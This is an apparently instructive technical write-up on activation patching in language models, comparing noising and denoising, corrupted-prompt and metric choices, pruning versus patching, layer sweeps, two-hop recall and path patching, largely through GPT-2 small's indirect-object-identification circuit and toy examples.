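Noising A and denoising B lead to the same state, but the experimenter compares that state with a different baseline in each case. Noising starts from the clean run (top row). In the AND arrangement, corrupting either input makes the answer wrong, so noising detects both A and B. In the OR arrangement, the other input keeps the answer right, so noising detects neither. Denoising starts from the corrupted run (bottom row). Restoring one input recovers the right answer under OR but not under AND, so denoising detects A and B only in the OR arrangement. Both methods detect C in either arrangement.

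In Heimersheim and Nanda's summary, noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Both terms are relative to the baseline. For example, A is unnecessary in the OR arrangement only while B is intact.

An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the AND case. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted. If the neuron needed only the head's output, restoring the head would have been enough, even though the head comes before the neuron.

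The outcome depends on the corrupted prompt. If the researcher replaces only "Nobel" and leaves "Peace" in place, the neuron already has one of its inputs, and denoising the head restores the answer. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between prompts for exploration. Small changes make denoising more sensitive and keep noising from flagging too many components. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit should track. The researcher then noises everything outside the circuit at once and checks that the behaviour persists.

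Denoising the neuron works without restoring the head because the neuron's saved activation already contains the result of every clean step before it. A high denoising score for a late component therefore doesn't show that the earlier steps are unimportant. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes.

The four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit nearly form such a cross-section. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports a normalised score of 1.04 after restoring their values in sentences with the second name swapped. In the noising direction, Wang and colleagues reversed both the position and the name information, which moved the logit difference about 95% of the way to the average for swapped prompts in the TransformerLens demo. As a group, these heads are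 nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for the choice between the two names.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own amount. They apply all three arrangements to edges, the connections along which one component's output enters another, and check them in a one-layer toy transformer. There, x is the sum of the values that inputs A and B write. Both write 1, except in the ADDER gate, where B writes 1.5. Corrupting an input sets its value to zero.

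| Gate | Output with both inputs | A only | B only | Neither | Noising effect of A, B | Denoising effect of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| ADDER: max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |

Only the ADDER gate gives the same scores in both directions. (The difference between the joint effect and the separate effects, which these gates show in its extreme forms, can also take any value in between.)

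Most methods that search for circuits automatically rely on noising, so they miss part or all of an OR gate, depending on how they search. A greedy search that removes branch A first leaves it out because the output doesn't change. Removing B then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps B. The order of the search determines which branch it keeps. A learned mask with a penalty on size also keeps only one branch, because the circuit fails without either and keeping both adds to the penalty. The mask's starting values determine which branch remains. A gradient method estimates all effects from the slope of the output in the intact model. In the toy OR gate, the output is flat around x = 2, so both branches score zero and the method drops the whole gate. Under denoising, the same three methods have the corresponding trouble with AND gates.

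Chen and colleagues address this by scoring every edge by both noising and denoising. They classify edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. They tested this on GPT-2 small using ACDC (greedy search), EdgePruning (learned mask) and EAP (gradients). The tasks were IOI, choosing a later year to complete a date range, and grammatical agreement. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges.

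Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, as one would expect if removing the noising-only circuit left working alternatives in place. The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how much the combination reduced the average count on the IOI task.

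| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EdgePruning | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 89.6 | 4.7 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 509.5 | 14.5 |

In line with this explanation, ACDC and EdgePruning keep an arbitrary branch of each OR gate, so their circuits vary from run to run, while EAP consistently keeps neither branch.

Adding the missing branches improved faithfulness little. With ACDC and EdgePruning, circuits found by noising alone reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found by combining noising and denoising, because one branch of an OR gate is enough to reproduce it. Denoising alone did worse because it misses parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that the fuller circuits have a practical advantage.

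Chen and colleagues checked their labels by removing one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR edges, removing one did little damage. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels therefore hold on average, but individual labels depend on where each search stops. For example, if the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, many ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND. The researchers made the two circuits equal in size, which kept such errors acceptably low by their measure but doesn't rule them out.

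In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. ADDER gates, such as the three name movers' combined effect on the logits, contributed most to the output. OR gates typically spanned the fewest layers and ADDER gates the most. If this holds more widely, either direction of patching can find many of a circuit's long-range connections, and noising mainly misses redundant connections between nearby layers.

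In one of the reported AND gates, induction heads need input from both previous-token and duplicate-token heads. This conflicts with the TransformerLens demo's account, in which duplicate-token and induction heads don't feed one another and both write to the S-inhibition heads.

### How the corrupted prompt defines the question

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption matters. In 500 IOI sentences, they either replaced names with other names or added Gaussian noise to the names' embeddings. They patched only in the denoising direction, restoring one head at a time at all positions, and measured the results by both logit difference and the probability of the right name. A head counted as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

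| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Unrelated names in the first clause | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Unrelated names in the first clause | Probability | 9.9 | None |
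| Noise on the second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the first-clause names | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the first-clause names | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Swapping the second name finds three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Putting unrelated names in the first clause finds no S-inhibition heads, but it finds all three name movers when the metric is logit difference.

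This follows from how the circuit works. After the swap, both names are still in the prompt, so a restored S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers from "John" to "Mary". With unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, so redirecting the name movers can only produce "Alice" or "Bob". Only a head whose own output carries "Mary" can restore that answer. The swap is therefore useful for finding the heads that work out which name to choose, while unrelated names help find the heads that deliver it.

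The eight experiments together found ten of the circuit's 26 heads with the expected sign. They missed both previous-token heads, all eight backup heads and three of the four induction heads. This is partly due to the cut-off. A few very strong heads raise the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off and excludes weaker heads. For example, the TransformerLens demo describes induction head 6.9 and duplicate-token head 3.0 as mattering a lot, but neither passed Zhang and Nanda's test with the same swap.

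Finer contrasts can separate signals that a simple swap changes together. When Wang and colleagues altered the position and name information in the S-inhibition heads' outputs separately, the resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The two signals roughly add up, as in an ADDER gate. The larger weight on position goes some way towards settling the question that Nanda raised about the map of layers and positions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 move the name to some extent, but mainly they move a pointer to where it first stood.

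### Noise instead of a second prompt

Gaussian noise is convenient because it needs no matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Besides removing information, it seems to disturb how the heads work. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. When the second name was swapped, they behaved the same way, with the two names' roles exchanged. When noise was added to the second name, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values fully repaired the swapped sentences but scored only 0.49 on the noised ones.

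Noise also gave head 0.10, a duplicate-token head, the wrong sign on the probability metric, making it appear to hurt performance. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappears.

The two kinds of corruption also give different results on other tasks. On the year task in GPT-2 small, with logit difference as the metric, replacing the year's last two digits identified five heads and noise identified eight, with only three in common. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise and concluded that facts depend on a band of MLP layers in the early-to-middle part of the model. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found the same peak around layer 16. The effects there were two to five times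 as large as with token replacement, which showed no clear peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, effects were more concentrated with token replacement than with noise, by a factor of up to four.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence. Their evidence that noise pushes the model into unnatural states comes mainly from the IOI task, and they call it tentative.

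### What the metric can hide

On swapped sentences, logit difference detects both negative name movers, but probability misses head 11.10. Restoring a negative head's clean output should make "Mary" less likely, but the model gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 on these sentences, so no patch can lower it by more than that. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which didn't reach the detection threshold of −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. Adding noise to the second name instead leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric then detects both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and the metric detected neither head. Noising should be less prone to this problem because it starts from clean sentences,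 where "Mary" has a probability of about 0.48 and removing a negative head can raise it.

Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability. In the factual recall experiments with token replacement, probability made the last token of the subject look 4.33 times as important as the middle ones, while logit difference gave a ratio of 1.22. A researcher using only probability would have been much more confident that the process happens at that last token.

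Other common metrics have related faults. Log probability stops rising much once the right answer is the top choice. Accuracy and rank change only when one token overtakes another, so the component that triggers the change can look important while others that contribute just as much show no effect. Logit difference avoids these problems because it is almost a linear function of the residual stream, to which each component adds its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several metrics, since they take little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most when the results conflict.

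Its main weakness is that it can rise even when the logit of the right answer does not. On a swapped prompt the model strongly favours "John", so a patch that only damages the model will lower the logit of "John" and look like a partial recovery. In the worked example, a patch that left both names with equal logits would score (0 + 3.20) / 6.54 = 0.49, even if it had restored no information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately exposes this problem. Replacing all three names also reduces the risk, because the corrupted run then has little preference between "Mary" and "John", and damaging the model can raise the score only slightly.

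## Steps in distant layers: what removal and patching each reveal

A pruning method that removes a head, lets all the later layers respond and measures the change in the output can detect an early step as easily as a late one. The common claim that head pruning misses mechanisms whose steps lie in distant layers, with other computation in between, is therefore too broad as a statement about pruning in general. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) make a version of this claim in *APP*. They found that pruning returned larger circuits than patching did, and they link the difference to pruning taking no account of how several heads interact.

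### A chain of three steps

A toy model shows why. The first token holds the number 2 in the clean prompt and 1 in the corrupted prompt. A head in layer 2 copies the number to a middle token. An MLP in layer 5 squares it there, and a head in layer 9 copies the square to the last token, where it becomes the model's output. The table gives the results of removing each component alone (setting its output to zero) and of patching each component alone.

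| Run | Layer 2 head writes | Layer 5 MLP writes | Layer 9 head writes (the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, layer 2 head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, MLP removed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, layer 9 head removed | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean, layer 2 head noised | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, MLP noised | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, layer 9 head noised | 2 | 4 | 1 |
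| Corrupted, layer 2 head denoised | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted, MLP denoised | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted, layer 9 head denoised | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Each removal lowers the output by 4, each noising patch lowers it by 3, and each denoising patch raises it by 3. The layer 2 and layer 9 heads have the same scores, although six layers lie between them and the later head never reads the number the earlier one wrote. Moving the heads further apart would not change the table.

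Removal and noising have effects of different sizes because they measure different things. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) restates a result from Khemais's companion paper for an idealised model in which each component adds its own term to a linear output. Patching a component changes the output in proportion to the difference between its values on the two prompts, while ablating it changes the output in proportion to its value on one prompt. Either effect can be larger. If the layer 2 head wrote 2 on both prompts, patching it would not change the output, but removing it would still lower the output by 4.

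The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning also detects the early head. If a gate ξ multiplies that head's output, and the model's output is used in place of the loss, the output is (2ξ)² = 4ξ², which has a slope of 8 at ξ = 1. Gates on the MLP and the layer 9 head each give a slope of 4. The early head is the most distant component, but it gets the highest score, twice its true effect, because its gradient passes back through the squaring step.

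### The early heads of the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a test on a trained model, GPT-2 small, using 1,000 IOI sentences. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced the head's output at every position with its output on a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, then let the later layers recompute. They ranked the heads by how far the logit difference fell. This replacement is noising, and it counts as removal because it is a form of resample ablation. They also ranked the heads by denoising.

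| Heads | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 14, 16, 5 | 139, 129, 63 |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | 26, 7 | 123, 62 |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2, 22, 9, 8 | 19, 59, 32, 52 |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6, 3, 1, 4 | 10, 8, 133, 7 |
| Name mover: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 142, 12, 10 | 2, 1, 3 |

Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads between 2nd and 26th. These heads act at earlier tokens and depend on later heads to move their results to the last token, yet several outrank the name movers, which write to the logits directly. Replacing the output of name mover 9.6 even raised the logit difference. In this circuit, removal therefore detects the distant steps but gives a misleading result for one of the steps nearest the output.

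A high rank doesn't guarantee a large effect. Replacing head 2.2 lowered the logit difference by only 0.06, compared with 1.08 for head 5.5, so a researcher with a strict cut-off would discard head 2.2. It still ranks 26th because most heads in the model have almost no effect on this task.

Denoising ranks the same nine heads between 19th and 139th. In the toy chain, restoring the first step restored everything because the later steps need no other input. Here, the name movers also need a "Mary" to copy, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead.

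Noising can also miss early heads, depending on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, noising leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26. If the names are swapped throughout the sentence, the repeated name stays in the same position, so the pointer that the induction heads supply would hardly change. Replacing only the second "John" with "Mary" does move that pointer, and Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 with that change.

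### Where the claim holds

Andersen and colleagues based their conclusion on FLAP, a pruning method that scores heads by the sizes of their weights and activations and tends to discard heads that matter only in certain contexts. FLAP does not measure how removing a head changes the output. In the toy chain, a score based on output size would be 2 for the head in layer 2 and 4 for the head in layer 9. An extra head that wrote 10 in a direction no later component reads would outrank both. The claim is true of such scores, but distance is not the cause, because they could equally miss an essential head with a small output in the last layer.

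Direct-effect scores understate the importance of early steps. When all later components are held at their original outputs, removing the layer 2 head or the MLP changes nothing, so each scores 0, while the layer 9 head scores 4. The pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues would also hide the loss if the square affected only where the layer 9 head attends.

Any method also misses steps that it does not test. Pruning only attention heads would find the heads in layers 2 and 9 but leave out the MLP, so a researcher might conclude that one head feeds the other directly. Comparing the heads' weights could confuse the researcher further, because the later head reads the direction in which the MLP writes the square, and the earlier head may write in a different direction. Patching has the same limitation when researchers apply it only to heads, as Andersen and colleagues did.

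Removing an early step can have no effect on the output when a parallel route does the same job, as in the OR arrangement. If a head in layer 3 copied the same number as the layer 2 head, and the MLP squared the larger of the two copies, removing or noising either head alone would leave the output at 4. Distance is again not the cause, since the two heads are in neighbouring layers.

Unlike a single round of removals, repeated pruning can lose a whole chain after cutting one step, even though every step had a high score at the start. Once a method has removed the layer 9 head from the original chain, the output is 0, so removing the layer 2 head has no further effect. A greedy method that rescores the remaining heads will then treat the layer 2 head as useless.

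Even an accurate list of scores doesn't show how the components are connected. Consider three heads in the same layer, each writing 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, with an output equal to the smallest of the three numbers. Removing any head lowers the output by 4 and noising any head lowers it by 3, as in the chain, so removal scores alone can't distinguish a sequence of steps from three simultaneous ones. Denoising can distinguish the two models, because restoring one of the three parallel heads leaves the smallest number at 1. Layer numbers limit which components could feed which, but they don't show that any connection exists.

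### Dating a step by layer and position

Patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time, as in the TransformerLens demo, can provide some of the missing information about the order of the steps. Restoring the clean stream at the start of a layer in the toy chain gives the following normalised scores.

| Position | Layers 0–2 | Layers 3–9 | Layers 10–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
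| Middle token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sweep shows that the information moves from the first token to the middle one in layer 2, then to the last token in layer 9. A list of component scores does not show in which layer each move happens.

The table doesn't show the MLP's contribution. Restoring the middle token before layer 5 supplies the number, which the MLP then squares, and restoring it after layer 5 supplies the square. Both patches give the full output. A patch replaces everything at its position, so the score is the same whether the patch comes before or after a transformation that uses only information at that position. Patching the MLP's output separately does locate the MLP.

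Patching one layer at a time can show where information changes form, if the two prompts differ in two respects that the model combines at different layers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) paired a prompt containing a story and a question about it, such as its city, with a prompt containing a different story and question. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 had no effect, so the model answered the second question about the second story. Patches after layer 27 made it give the first prompt's answer. Between layers 15 and 16, patches made it answer the *first* question about the *second* story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. At that point the last token carries the request but not yet the answer, which later layers retrieve from whichever story is present.

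Variengien and Winsor found the same pattern in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, across 18 models from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. The model may work out the request before the layer at which it reaches the last token. In Pythia-2.8b, patching success jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model had already done much of the work at the question's tokens and that attention then moved the result.

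Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, applied similar patches to simple factual prompts and word transformations. In "The capital of France is", the relation is "capital of" and the entity is France. To find the layer at which the relation reaches the last token, Agarwal replaced that token's state with its state from a prompt asking for the language of France, and counted how often the model answered "French". To trace the entity, Agarwal used a prompt about Japan and patched either the country's token or the last token.

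| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect at the last token | Entity patch stops working at the entity token and starts working at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layers 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layers 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layers 24–26 |

In early layers, patching the entity token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, and patching the last token did so in about 2%. In late layers, the figures were 2–4% for the entity token and 88–97% for the last token. The order in which the relation and entity become active is more reliable than the exact layers. Agarwal tested every other layer and counted the relation as active once patches succeeded more than 40% of the time in two consecutive tests. Raising the threshold to 50% moves the relation from layer 6 to layer 14 in Llama-3.2-3B,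 but it still comes before the entity in all four models.

### From a date to a component

Sweeps locate information, but finding the component that moved or produced it takes further work because each layer contains many heads and an MLP, and several layers may contribute. Agarwal acknowledges that the mechanism carrying the entity to the last token remains unidentified. The heads involved may also differ between prompts that give the same sweep results. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that attend to the city in a story and raise its logit only when the city has a particular name, such as Cusco.

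Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, started with a sweep across layers and then narrowed to individual heads. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and patched in the residual stream from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word was very effective in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. A simple classifier could still predict the coming rhyme from the stream at the line break in those models, so information can be present at a position without the model using it from there.

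Ma and Rui then patched single heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma-3-27B at the line break, and none had a measurable effect. Next, they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top ones together. Patching one, two or three heads did almost nothing, while patching five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time, about three-quarters of the effect of patching the whole stream. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30. Single-head scores would not have identified any of them because they share a step, even though they are close together. The early heads of the IOI circuit can be identified from single-head scores, even though they are widely separated.

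### Patching several layers together

When patching single layers has weak effects, researchers sometimes patch a window of adjacent layers and slide it through the model. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study factual recall, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. A window's score is the joint effect of all its layers, even when a graph plots it at the middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda compared window scores with the sum of the corresponding single-layer scores in GPT-2 XL. If the layers acted independently, the two would match. They used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues had done. The window's peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer scores had only a faint peak, at layer 15.

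Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for the larger effect of restoring a window of adjacent MLPs together. If only one MLP is restored, the next one still receives corrupted information from the residual stream, and its output can undo part of the repair; restoring both prevents this. Adjacent layers may also complete a step together that none could complete alone. Under either explanation the larger effect is real, but neither justifies assigning it to the layer at the window's centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the separate effects are small.

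Patching windows of layers works poorly for locating steps in distant layers. In the 12-layer toy chain, the steps are in layers 2, 5 and 9, so each of the eight possible five-layer windows contains at least one of them. Restoring any one step restores the output, so every window scores 1 when all its heads and MLPs are restored, and the graph is flat. Single-component patches on the same model identify exactly the three steps.

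Redundant components in distant layers cause the opposite problem. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, and a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 9 each supply a 4. Removing any five-layer window leaves at least one of these heads working, so the output doesn't change. A window large enough to remove both must cover layers 2 to 9, but it also removes everything else in those eight layers, so the researcher can't attribute the loss to the two heads. To isolate their effect, the researcher has to remove just that pair and let the layers between them run normally. A 12-layer model has 66 pairs of layers, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, so researchers usually need some idea of where to look.

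### Two-hop questions

Questions that require two facts in sequence are a natural example of steps in distant layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced these steps in six models with between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into another that leads the model to describe an entity. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector encoded him in a form the model can decode. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became decodable at the end of "Imagine" at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer at the last token at layer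 16.9. These averages cover only the correctly answered questions on which decoding succeeded, 49% for the bridge and 71% for the answer.

To find the layers where information travels between the two positions, Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers at a time. They combined this with two methods of reading the bridge entity at the last token. For questions LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the first sign of transfer came at layer 15.5 on average. The layers found for the three steps fit a sequence of early recall, transfer and later recall.

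Many failures fit this sequence too. Models often answer both single questions correctly but fail on the combined one, perhaps because the bridge entity appears after the layers that could have used it. Removal helps little here because there is no correct answer to disrupt. Biran and colleagues instead copied a vector from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could process it again. Depending on the model and position, this "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions. They counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model offers hundreds of combinations, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what repeated processing could repair than to the success rate of a usable method.

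In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same failure in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact separately but combined only some of them in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new combinations only if their second fact had appeared in the two-hop training questions. A representation of the bridge entity formed by layer 5. To test whether the upper layers could use it in a general form, Zhang and colleagues replaced its vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. The replacement worked more often as training continued, and accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time.

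They attribute the failures to the upper layers. When the model answers a single question, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact starting from a bridge entity unless two-hop training requires it. Training only the upper layers on the facts they had not learned to look up, supplied as internal vectors instead of words, substantially improved the failing cases. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the timing of the layers alone, although the model was small and its world was artificial.

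Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the second step in larger pretrained models by supplying the bridge entity directly. Shi recorded the model's vector for, say, Japan in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" a given person. This worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, but failed in late layers. It raised accuracy on the second step from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.22–0.34 when the country was named outright. Qwen2.5-7B kept drawing on the bridge entity much later than the insertion results suggest, since blocking attention to it left the answers intact only from layer 24 of 28 onwards. The entity therefore has to be in place by the time the model starts to use it, and stay there for many layers.

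The same patch can show which step has failed. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models stated the new facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. On a fill-in version of these questions, replacing the bridge vector with the model's ordinary representation of the new country raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The second step was therefore still working, but the first was giving it the wrong input. The result doesn't identify the heads or MLP layers that perform either step.

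Vision-language models sometimes fail for a related reason. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that the text models underlying three LLaVA systems use early MLP layers at an entity's tokens to recall facts about it, but that the LLaVA systems can't do this when the entity appears in an image. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed similar pathways for images and text.

The steps in a longer chain of facts don't always appear in order across the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity did at the subject (layer 5.6). They found no such inversion on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many associated facts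 at once, including some from later steps, and deeper attention layers select among them.

This limits what a timetable of layers can establish. An answer that is decodable early may come from a direct association between the subject and the answer. That association runs alongside the chain and could keep the output correct after a researcher removes one of the chain's steps. The early answer may also have no effect on the output, like the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B. Blocking a connection, or patching what one component sends to another, can help distinguish these cases.

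## Tracing which component feeds which

Patching an S-inhibition head shows that it affects the answer, but not which later components use its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace the IOI circuit, tests one connection at a time. It changes one component's (the sender's) contribution to one input of another (the receiver), while leaving the sender's contributions along other routes unchanged.

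### Four runs for one connection

The procedure needs an original sentence and a matching one with three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output set to its altered value and all other heads frozen at their saved outputs. Let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute. Record the input that would reach the receiver, such as its query vector.
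4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Let all later components recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks any route that passes through a third head. In step 4 the sender writes its normal output again, so other components that read it directly are unaffected.

The search works backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues first took the final residual stream at the token "to" as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Altering name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and altering negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

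The name movers then became the receivers. Their values seemed to need no further explanation, since these heads mostly copy whatever token they attend to. Their keys at "Mary" seemed unlikely to contain much information about the task, because that name comes so early in the sentence. The remaining input to trace was their queries at "to".

To test S-inhibition head 7.9, for example, step 3 replaces its output with the one it would have in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Step 4 then gives the resulting queries to the name movers. Patching each of four heads this way clearly lowered the logit difference: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This shows that the S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Patching the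 output of head 7.9 in the ordinary way could not show this, because the logit difference would also fall if the head wrote "Mary" directly to the logits.

Repeating the procedure with the S-inhibition heads as receivers identified the duplicate-token and induction heads as senders. Tracing the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Tracing the induction heads' queries found no significant senders, which ruled out a different way of building an induction head that Olsson and colleagues had described in GPT-2.

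Path patching can also separate effects that an ordinary patch would combine into one net score. For example, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt through those heads' keys.

### Freezing or recomputing the MLP layers

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in step 3, so a "direct" connection between two heads may pass through one or more MLPs. Other researchers treat each MLP as a separate component and freeze it unless it is the sender or receiver. The three-step chain from the previous section shows the difference. In that chain, an MLP squares a number on its way from a layer 2 head to a layer 9 head. The clean output is 4 and the corrupted output is 1.

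| Connection patched | Drop in output, MLP recomputed | Drop in output, MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 head to layer 9 head | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 head to MLP | 3 | 3 |
| MLP to layer 9 head | 3 | 3 |

Both results for the two heads are correct. Recomputing the MLP shows that the early head influences the later one by some route that doesn't include a third head, and freezing the MLP shows that this influence isn't direct.

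The link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers is ambiguous in the same way, since the MLPs in layers 7 to 9 could carry part of the signal. Two published circuits for the same behaviour can differ in their connections because of this choice alone.

### Testing many paths at once

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single connections to whole explanations. The researcher lists the paths from input to output that supposedly matter. Those paths receive the original text and all others receive a different text. If the explanation is right, the model's output should hardly change. The method duplicates any component whose output goes to several places, so that each path has its own copy of the input.

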